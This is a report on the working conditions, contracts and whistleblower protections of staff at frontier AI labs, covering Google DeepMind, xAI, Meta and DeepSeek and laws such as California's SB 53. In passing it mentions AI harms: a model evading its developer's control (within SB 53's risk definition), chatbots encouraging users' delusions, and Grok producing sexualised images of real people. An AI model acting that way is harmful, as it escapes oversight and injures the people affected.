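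A win would not oblige Google to negotiate about weapons. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to cover more. Management has relied on this limit, according to the two anonymous union supporters Steinhorn interviewed, and it is right about the law on this point.

The right to refuse may be easier to pursue than the other demands, because it concerns what an employee's job includes. British unions can lawfully call a strike only over matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term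 excusing its members from such broadcasts.

DeepMind's organisers could demand a conscience clause instead of an end to military contracts. However, the House of Lords has cautioned that a union cannot turn a political dispute into an employment dispute just by asking for a new contract term. The organisers' case would be stronger if managers had told members to do military work.

They would also have to define what counts as a military project. The developer who spoke to The National pointed out that models built for civilian purposes can also analyse drone footage in Gaza. An engineer who makes Gemini better at reading video helps every customer, including the Pentagon. A clause limited to work for named military customers would not have helped Liguori, who worked on the electricity grid. A broader clause could excuse staff from most work on Google's main product, which management is unlikely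 to accept.

### The lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori's resignation also drew attention to a lifetime non-disparagement clause in DeepMind's British contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier in October over Google's military work, published the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, he says he raised this formally in September and nothing changed.

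Other staff then checked their contracts and found the same clause. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel. On 30 October a Google executive told them the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. A few days later a spokesperson said Google had removed the restriction on former employees from the terms for new hires.

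NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that employees told the Washington Post they also wanted the clause removed from existing contracts. British law already voids a contract term to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure, but much criticism of a military contract would not qualify as one. By December, Google was looking to amend the existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn.

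Staff made more progress in two weeks on this clause than in two years of petitions on military contracts. The company only had to rewrite a document, as OpenAI did with its exit agreement, and suing a new mother for talking about Gaza would have looked bad.

### Can an engineer refuse a lawful weapons project?

Suppose a manager tells an engineer on the Gemini team to improve the model's ability to identify vehicles in drone footage. The project is legal, and the customer is the US military. The engineer, who manages nobody, refuses to do the work.

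Under at-will employment, Google can dismiss a California employee the same day she refuses military work. Employees can sometimes sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, as Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student, notes in an article on AI whistleblowers. But a court would have to find a public policy that protects her refusal, which is unlikely when the work is lawful and for the US armed forces.

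California's labour code forbids employers to punish employees for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law or regulation. A state appeal court held in 2019 that the employee must prove the activity would actually break the law, even if she honestly believed it would. The rule could protect the engineer if the project involved illegal surveillance of Americans, but not if she refused a legal project because she considered it immoral. Because the military work is classified, she may also never learn enough to prove that it is illegal.

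US federal safety law lets employees refuse a task when they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have asked the employer to remove the danger, and have no time to wait for an inspector. It protects the people doing the work, so it does not cover an engineer who is safe herself but whose software may endanger people thousands of miles away.

In the United States, an employee who refuses military work would be better protected if she acted with colleagues, although the protection has gaps. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It normally doesn't cover one person refusing on her own behalf. It may also not cover a group protest about what a customer does with the product, unless the group connects the protest to its members' own working conditions. Employees may strike, but the law does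 not protect people who stay at work on full pay and refuse only the tasks they dislike. A research strike confined to Gemini could therefore get everyone in it dismissed. Employees can also lose protection by occupying an office, as the Nimbus protesters did.

An engineer who refuses military work may have her best American claim under religious discrimination law. Employers must accommodate sincere religious beliefs, and federal guidelines extend this to moral beliefs held as strongly as religious ones. Under a 2023 Supreme Court ruling, an employer that refuses must show that accommodation would substantially burden its business. Google would find that hard to show if it could move the engineer to another team. A lifelong Quaker pacifist would have a good case, but someone willing to build weapons for a government she trusted more than this one probably would not.

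The Supreme Court dealt with a similar refusal in 1981. Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, quit an Indiana foundry after it transferred him to making tank turrets. The court ruled that the state could not deny him unemployment benefits. But he did not get his old job back, and the case did not concern whether his employer should have found him other work.

Google needs a fair reason to dismiss an engineer in London once she has worked there for two years, a qualifying period that falls to six months on 1 January 2027. Refusing a lawful and reasonable instruction can count as misconduct. An employment tribunal would decide whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed her, not whether the project was moral. It would look at her contract, any warnings, and whether Google had considered giving her other work. If Google had hired her to improve electricity grids and dismissed her within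 a week of her refusal, she might well win. Tribunals usually award money and seldom order an employer to take someone back.

British equality law protects philosophical beliefs as well as religious ones, from the first day of employment. The belief must be serious, coherent and more than an opinion based on current information. Pacifism can qualify, but a view that one particular war or contract is wrong is more likely to count as an opinion. Even a pacifist has no absolute right to refuse military work, because Google could argue that assigning staff where it needs them is a proportionate way to run its business. That argument is weaker for a company with thousands of engineers than for a small weapons contractor.

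British safety law, unlike the American rule, protects employees who take appropriate steps to keep other people safe from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. An engineer might try to rely on this on behalf of civilians in a war zone. She would probably fail, because the danger would depend on later decisions by soldiers and officials, and Parliament wrote the rule with workplaces in mind.

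An engineer who simply thinks a lawful weapons project is wrong therefore has no general right to refuse it in either country. She has more protection in London, where Google must at least justify dismissing her.

### Reassignment as a favour

In practice, when an engineer is reluctant to do military work, a manager will often find someone else. The engineer might do the work poorly, and a lab that has spent months recruiting her has good reason to keep her. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind is so worried about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. In 2018, Microsoft made a general offer to support employees who objected to its military work in moving to other projects.

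Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the company wants. A new manager can end it, and nothing prevents him from holding it against the employee in promotion decisions. It also works best for those who need it least, because a famous researcher can choose her projects, while a junior engineer on a work visa may not dare to ask. The engineer could enforce a right to refuse even if her manager thought her objection foolish. No frontier lab appears to have published a contract that grants such a right for lawful military work.

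If Google reassigned objectors, it would presumably still deliver the drone software, perhaps with engineers who have fewer doubts about it. Reassignment may be enough for someone who wants to avoid taking part, but Liguori wanted the work to stop, and concluded that individual gestures and petitions were too weak. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said, according to HR NEWS.

### DeepMind's non-compete clauses

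An engineer who resigns may have to wait before working for a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some British staff to non-compete clauses of six months, and some senior researchers to a year, generally on full pay. Google said it used such clauses selectively. Abdullahi's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reported frustration with the terms.

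Abdullahi reports that some London researchers considered moving to California to escape their noncompete clauses. In 2023 the state extended its ban on such clauses to agreements signed elsewhere. Moving is still risky, because Google could ask an English court for an order against a researcher before she leaves.

Full pay makes the wait bearable, and a non-compete clause doesn't necessarily stop her from joining a university or a charity. But much of what she knows about frontier models can go out of date in a year.

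## xAI, Meta and DeepSeek: working conditions under a controlling founder

At xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, the founder who controls the company also runs it, so an employee who disagrees with him has nobody higher up to appeal to. Google's founders also hold most of its votes, but they leave management to Sundar Pichai.

### xAI's legal form

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required the company to consider everyone it dealt with, including employees, and to publish a yearly report on its public impact after an outside assessment. xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. The change became widely known only in 2025, when CNBC reported it, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

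Employees lost little that they could have enforced in court, but they lost the yearly report, which an employee worried about safety could have compared with what she saw at work.

xAI took over the social network X in March 2025, before SpaceX took over xAI. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. Staff who hold SpaceX shares have almost no say as shareholders. Under the bylaws that SpaceX drew up for its stock market listing, only holders of at least 3 percent of the shares can sue directors on the company's behalf. On the share count in its June prospectus, that is more than 375 million shares.

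### Who left xAI, and why

xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resigned on 9 and 10 February 2026, days after the merger. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported that six of the company's 12 founders, a group that includes Musk, had left. In mid-March, when only two of his 11 co-founders remained, Musk said that xAI "wasn't built right" and that he was rebuilding it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). Those two had reportedly also left by 28 March (The Next Web, 2026, *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company*).

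Many employees other than the founders also left. Wayt's *The SpaceXAI Exodus* reports that more than 50 researchers and engineers working on xAI's Grok models have left since the merger. That total includes both resignations and dismissals, so it does not show how many people chose to leave.

Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026) collects public statements by several people who left. Musk said only that a reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people". Tech Brew interpreted this as a claim that he had pushed Wu and Ba out.

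| Who left | Reason given | What others have said |
|---|---|---|
| Igor Babuschkin, co-founder | To start a venture capital firm | – |
| Greg Yang, co-founder | Lyme disease, with symptoms he noticed after overworking at xAI | – |
| Tony Wu, co-founder | Time for his "next chapter" | Musk implied that he had removed people |
| Jimmy Ba, co-founder | No clear reason; he promised to stay close to the team | The same, and a former engineer accuses him of blocking safety work |
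| Vahid Kazemi, engineer | AI labs all build the same thing, which bored him | – |

None of them named safety as the reason. That explanation comes from anonymous former employees who spoke to The Verge. One said that many colleagues were disillusioned with Grok's sexual content and lack of safety standards, and others complained that xAI never got ahead of its rivals. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* links these complaints to the founders' departures in its headline, but the article doesn't identify the sources as founders. The complaints are evidence about working conditions at xAI, but only weak evidence about why Wu or Ba left.

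### Safety work at xAI

The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company dissolved it, and Google's AI responsibility team has 90. Companies define safety work differently, so these team sizes are only roughly comparable, but two or three people could not test a frontier model thoroughly. A former employee quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last* called safety a "dead org at xAI".

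Devin Kim, who joined xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position, has made the most detailed accusation under his own name. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX's planned listing. Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI's neglect of safety would lead it to break the law, for example by helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. He alleges that Ba, his supervisor, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court appears to have ruled on his claims by early December.

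Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored the instruction. The Verge's sources blame Musk, who they say regarded safety measures as censorship. Both accounts could be right, because someone can want to test whether a model would help with weapons and still dislike limits on sexual or political content. If Kim's account is accurate, even the support of a founder with complete control did not protect an employee from the manager between them.

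The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, named Kim its president shortly before he sued. Its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, was still a safety adviser to xAI in February. Hendrycks was therefore in a good position to hear both sides, though Kim's appointment does not prove his claims.

After Wu and Ba left, Musk divided xAI into four areas: the chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and a project to build a software company run by AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the areas is devoted to safety. Any safety staff within them would presumably report to people whom Musk judges by speed.

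### Meta's AI groups

Mark Zuckerberg owned roughly 13 percent of Meta's shares in 2025 but controlled about 61 percent of its votes, so he could replace any directors who tried to dismiss him.

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg used his control of Meta to rebuild its AI work around new people. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta split the division into four groups in August. In October it cut about 600 jobs in the division but spared the group with most of the expensive new hires.

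The highest figures for Meta's pay offers are the least certain. Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but he was trying to keep those staff, and Meta's chief technology officer accused him of exaggerating. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, had turned down an offer worth as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta later that year. The New York Times reported an offer of about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, with up to $100 million in the first year.

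These packages are far from typical. The Journal put average stock-based pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is itself extraordinarily high for a technology company.

Some researchers left despite the pay, including two who returned to OpenAI within weeks of joining the new division. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's research lab in 2013 and was its best-known scientist, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to start a company. He had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and Meta was investing heavily in them. He later criticised Wang as inexperienced and said nobody could tell a researcher like him what to do. LeCun could disagree with Zuckerberg publicly for years because he was famous and could easily find another job, so his case is little evidence of how Meta would treat an unknown engineer who did the same.

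### DeepSeek and its employees' passports

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and financed it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. According to company records from early 2025, he held about 84 percent of its shares and people connected with High-Flyer held the rest. He had no outside investors to answer to, though he must still satisfy the Chinese government.

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and could not travel abroad freely. It relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not publicly confirmed the practice. The report is plausible because Chinese state bodies and some state-owned companies have long held the passports of staff with access to sensitive information. Two weeks earlier, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United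 States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or be detained by a foreign government.

It is unclear how many employees gave up their passports, whether they could get them back for a holiday, and whether the idea came from Liang or from officials. If it came from officials, it is better evidence about the Chinese state than about founder control. Either way, the effect on an employee who wants to object is much the same. A DeepSeek researcher without a passport has to stay within reach of both her employer and the authorities, whereas an American researcher who falls out with her lab can take a job in London or speak to a foreign newspaper and fly home.

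### Hours, turnover and monitoring compared

Nobody has published a reliable survey of working hours at frontier labs. Kazemi told NBC News that he regularly worked 12-hour days at xAI, including on weekends and holidays. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in 2025 that he had worked most weekends, and until 11 or midnight most nights, to launch a coding product. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on Gemini that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. Former DeepSeek employees told Reuters that they had usually worked eight-hour days.

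Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #142*, claimed that weeks of 80 hours or more were becoming the norm at AI startups. Allwork.Space's *AI Promised A Four-Day Workweek. Tech Workers Say They’re Working 90-Hour Weeks* (2026) relays similar accounts that workers, including an anonymous former OpenAI employee, gave the BBC. This evidence is all anecdotal, and people with extreme schedules are more likely to talk about them. Hours worked in a launch month are also a poor guide to hours worked over a year.

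Turnover is easier to compare. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 how many employees stayed at several companies for two years.

| Lab | Reported hours | Staff who stayed two years |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 12-hour days, seven days a week (one engineer) | No comparable figure |
| Meta | No comparable account | 64% |
| DeepSeek | About eight hours a day (a few former staff) | No comparable figure |
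| OpenAI | Late nights and most weekends before a launch (one engineer) | 67% |
| Anthropic | No comparable account | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 60 hours a week (Brin's recommendation) | 78% |

The estimates predate the hiring war of summer 2025, and Meta's seems to cover the whole company. Founder retention is a cruder measure, but it allows a comparison with xAI. All 11 of Musk's co-founders left xAI in three years. At Anthropic, all seven co-founders still had a vote in Founder LLC this autumn, more than five years after starting the company.

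xAI and Meta have both monitored staff closely. In July 2025 xAI told the workers who train Grok to install Hubstaff, a productivity tracker, even on their personal computers if they had no company machine. xAI said the software would streamline work and give "clearer insights into daily tutoring activities", according to The Daily Beast. After Business Insider asked about the order, the company let them wait for a work laptop. Two months later, Business Insider reported, it dismissed about 500 of them, roughly a third of the team.

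In 2026 Meta began installing software on its American employees' computers that records keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks, and occasionally takes screenshots. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reported that workers were on edge about the software and a new round of layoffs. Meta wants to use the recordings to train AI, but an employee drafting a complaint cannot easily be sure that nobody else will look at them. OpenAI's inspection of researchers' phones was narrower because it concerned one suspected leak.

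All the leading American labs also keep secrets from their staff. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI restricted discussion of some models to approved members of a project. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that Anthropic limits how many people know about each of its most valuable efficiency improvements. The New York Times reported that Meta seated Wang's researchers apart from other staff, next to Zuckerberg. These reports do not show which lab is strictest.

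At xAI, two employees left after speaking publicly about their work. Benjamin De Kraker said he resigned in February 2025 because the company had told him to delete a post ranking its unreleased Grok 3 model or lose his job. Sulaiman Ghori left within days of a podcast interview in which he described engineers sleeping in pods and said Musk had offered a colleague a Cybertruck for getting a training run going within 24 hours. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* notes that neither xAI nor Musk has confirmed a link between the interview and his departure.

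### How these conditions make it harder to object

Someone who works 12 hours a day, seven days a week, and sleeps eight hours a night has 28 hours a week left for meals, travel, family and everything else. Raising a serious concern takes many hours of checking the evidence, finding colleagues who saw the same thing and perhaps consulting a lawyer. An employee with so little free time may well wait until after the launch, when the warning can no longer affect it.

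Employees with large unvested grants can lose a lot of money if they object and then resign or are fired. If Deitke's reported package paid $100 million in the first year, resigning or losing his job at the end of that year would cost him the remaining $150 million. Vesting terms can reduce this pressure for new employees. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI and xAI both dropped their minimum waiting period for new employees' equity in 2025, so a new employee who objects and leaves early can keep what she has earned so far.

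Once employees have been paid, money can make it easier for them to leave. The Decoder reports that several former xAI employees used proceeds from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies. Being able to afford to leave helps explain xAI's high turnover, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to stay and change a decision.

Restricting what staff know weakens their objections. Suppose one engineer at a lab knows that a model failed a test, and another knows that managers have brought its release forward by a month. Neither fact alone gives much reason to complain. If the engineers may not discuss their projects with each other, the danger may be clear only to the managers who set the schedule. A manager can also tell either engineer, perhaps truthfully, that they do not know the whole story.

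All of this matters more under a controlling founder, because the employee needs to persuade one particular person. A source told The Verge that at xAI, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

### Would a founder give up profit for safety?

The best argument for founder control is that nobody can punish the founder for an expensive decision. An ordinary chief executive who held back a profitable model for a year might be replaced by one who would release it, but Musk and Zuckerberg would keep their jobs. Musk is clearly willing to lose money on things he cares about. SpaceX, including xAI, lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). A founder can also act within hours, without first winning over a board.

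xAI faced a decision of this kind around the start of 2026, when users of X were getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women without their consent, and allegedly of children. Musk could have switched off image generation that day. The cost would have been small compared with SpaceX's losses, and he needed nobody's permission. Instead, xAI first limited the feature on X to paying subscribers and announced a broader block in mid-January, after governments in several countries had intervened. CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal.

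Musk's control of xAI did not lead it to make even a small sacrifice for safety quickly. A company with an ordinary board might have been just as slow, and Musk might respond differently to a model that could help someone build a weapon. But if he regarded limits on Grok as censorship, as the former employee said, he may not have seen them as a safety matter at all. A founder with enough power to ignore investors who want more profit can also ignore staff who see a danger he doesn't.

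A founder could make a promise of restraint more believable by giving an independent committee the right to stop a release, as OpenAI's agreement with California does. But that would mean giving up some of the control that is supposed to make the restraint possible.

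## Whistleblower law and company reporting channels

Devin Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025 for warning about safety. California's whistleblower law for AI companies took effect on 1 January 2026, so he probably has to rely on older rules. Under the new law, a case like his would depend on the employee's job, who received the warning and what kind of harm it described.

Older American law mostly protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, covers any employee who reasonably suspects a violation and tells a government agency, a manager or a colleague able to correct it. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter objected that many of the dangers its signers feared were legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) repeats the objection and adds that Daniel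 Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing an OpenAI exit agreement that would have limited what he could say.

### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. xAI's affiliates include SpaceX, so their combined revenue is well above that threshold.

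The strongest protection belongs to a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests whether models can help make biological weapons clearly qualifies, but a pretraining researcher who sees the results of those tests probably does not. The definition also appears to exclude independent contractors, because it uses the word "employee". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

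"Illusion" is too strong a word, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee can report breaches of these duties under section 1102.5, a right that SB 53 expressly preserves. If a lab's framework requires a biological test before each release and managers skip it, the pretraining researcher can tell the attorney general with legal protection. She lacks that protection if the lab complies with a weak framework and the model is still dangerous.

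### Which dangers count, and who may hear of them

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
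- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage, and neither does harm from the federal government's lawful activities. The definition therefore does not cover an engineer's concerns about a legal weapons contract. It also requires a "single incident", so a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides in 60 different homes would not pose a catastrophic risk under the statute.

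A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" because of such a risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The belief doesn't have to turn out to be correct. A general fear that AI will end badly is unlikely to be specific enough, but a test result for a model about to be released might be.

A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the state's Office of Emergency Services, although SB 53 requires that office to collect reports of critical safety incidents, including reports from the public. An employee who reports to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5 instead and show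 that she suspected a breach of the law.

### The anonymous channel and the remedies

Large developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report these concerns anonymously inside the company. Every month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share each report and its response with its officers and directors, except any accused in that report. It must also tell covered employees about their rights, through a permanent notice at work or a written notice every year.

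If the company punishes a whistleblower, she can sue. She must show that her disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

OpenAI dismissed the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove that her objections led to the dismissal. SB 53 makes such claims easier to prove when an employee has raised a catastrophic risk, but her objections concerned sexual content and children's safety.

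A court can award a successful employee her lawyers' fees. It can also order temporary relief, such as her return to work, while the case continues. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the company's action would frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the temporary relief. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failures to publish, report or follow the framework, but not for retaliation.

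### The federal bill

Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may already protect staff of listed companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. Anthropic's staff came under the Act when the company listed. Like the SEC rule that OpenAI's whistleblowers relied on in 2024, the Act covers reports that a company misled investors about a danger, but not reports of the danger alone.

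The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would go much further. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties, and has no threshold for the size of the model or the company. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House version is H.R.3460.

Whistleblowers could report three things: an AI-related violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about OpenAI's security would fit the second category. The third has no minimum number of victims, and the danger need not come from a single incident, so it could cover chatbots that encourage users' delusions,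 which Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives as an example of harm.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement agencies and any member of Congress, and to supervisors or colleagues with the power to act. An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No contract could take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

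Double back pay may still be a small part of what a dismissed whistleblower lost. Suppose a company dismisses a researcher with a salary of $350,000 and $4 million in unvested equity, and she wins her case after 18 months. She lost $525,000 in salary, so she receives $1.05 million plus interest. She is less certain to recover the equity. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the case law on unvested equity unsettled and want the bill to mention such equity explicitly.

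An employee must first complain to the Labor Department, and can sue if it has not made a final decision within 180 days. The first complaint is due within 90 days, because the bill borrows its procedure from an aviation law with that deadline. The lawsuit must be filed within six years of the retaliation or three years of learning the key facts. Legal 500 describes a six-year period for claims, but that limit does not apply to the first complaint. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as allowing the later of the two lawsuit deadlines, though it does not say so. Their reading would explain why the bill also sets an outer limit of ten years, but a cautious employee would file by the earlier date.

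### Proposed amendments and the bill's prospects

Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They fear that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could cite a cosmetic response as its defence. The law protecting federal civil servants uses nearly the same danger test without that phrase.

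This overstates her burden a little, because the bill protects a report of anything she "reasonably believes" to be a violation. But a tester who finds a danger and tells her manager the same afternoon cannot yet believe that the company has failed to respond, so the earliest and most useful warning might go unprotected.

They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws and to protect people who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal. They would extend it to outside evaluators, who often work for a separate organisation and receive no money from the lab. The history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act supports this extension. In 2010, Grassley and another senator complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the law to include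 subsidiaries.

The other proposals deal with pressure that can't be measured in lost pay. A company would have to justify any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure, and could not threaten an employee's visa. Fines for retaliation could reach 1 percent of worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

The bill has wide support but has not passed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, which handles the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut any senator can block. The attempt evidently failed, because the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

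Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help the bill's Democratic sponsors, but Democrats also have many other AI bills to consider.

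### Would federal law displace California's?

Grassley's bill has no clause displacing state law, unlike the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft would displace, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

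Section 1102.5 would almost certainly survive federal preemption because it applies to employers of every kind. SB 53's whistleblower rules are harder to classify. California could argue that they regulate employment because they are in the Labor Code, but a lab could argue that they regulate AI development because they apply only to frontier developers. Even if they survived, covered employees would lose one of their two grounds for reporting under SB 53 if Congress displaced the state's transparency rules. They could still use section 1102.5 to report breaches of the new federal duties, which would include safety frameworks and outside audits.

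Trahan has since been reworking another bill by the same two representatives, the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say the new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. California's protections would then have a good chance of surviving. It is unclear how the draft bill that Anthropic circulated would treat them. Staff should check whether any revised version preserves state employment law by name.

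### New York, Illinois, Europe and Britain

Unlike California's, New York's general whistleblower law covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. It protects employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is such a danger or violation, or who object to or refuse to take part in it. Before going to a public body, they must try in good faith to tell their employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious or another exception applies.

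In September 2026 New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an online portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Since 2025 Illinois has also protected employees who report such dangers in good faith, though few people who build frontier models work there.

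Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can report inside the company or directly to the authorities. The European Commission's AI Office has had an online reporting tool since November 2025. An employer with at least 50 workers must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. If an employer treats a whistleblower badly after a report, it must prove that it had another reason for doing so.

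The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but some dangers break no law. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, an employee could report her company's failure to address a serious danger as a breach. This works best for staff in the EU, such as those in Dublin or Paris. An engineer in San Francisco can report to the AI Office, but she would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

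British law protects workers who disclose information they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to someone's health or safety, among other failures. The activity causing the danger may be legal, but the danger must already exist or be "likely". An appeal tribunal once took "likely" to mean more probable than not, which could exclude a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, though a worker could argue that such a chance is itself a danger. Dismissal for a protected disclosure is unfair from the first day of employment, and compensation has no upper limit. Workers can also go public under stricter conditions, for example when they reasonably fear punishment or a cover-up and going public is reasonable in the circumstances.

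### What the companies offer

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The company has an anonymous hotline, and in its 2025 Preparedness Framework it invites any employee to report breaches of the framework under that policy. Under Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy, reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer can go to directors. These are the clearest routes for reporting a concern about a model, although they may have changed in later versions of the policies.

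Alphabet and Meta have general codes of conduct with anonymous reporting lines, so warnings about a dangerous model go through the same channel as complaints about expenses and harassment. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework gives staff no separate channel for reporting breaches. xAI promised in its August 2025 risk framework that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but they largely had that right already, so the promise adds little.

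The law requires the board's audit committee at a listed company to accept anonymous complaints from staff about accounting and auditing. Employees of Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic can therefore report these concerns without going through their managers, but the requirement does not cover a complaint about a skipped model test.

SB 53's quarterly reports to directors matter more for safety, but their value depends on the board. SpaceX's directors, for example, owe their seats to Elon Musk. At OpenAI, the reports should also reach Zico Kolter of the safety committee, while Anthropic's trustees would have to ask for them or hear about them from the board.

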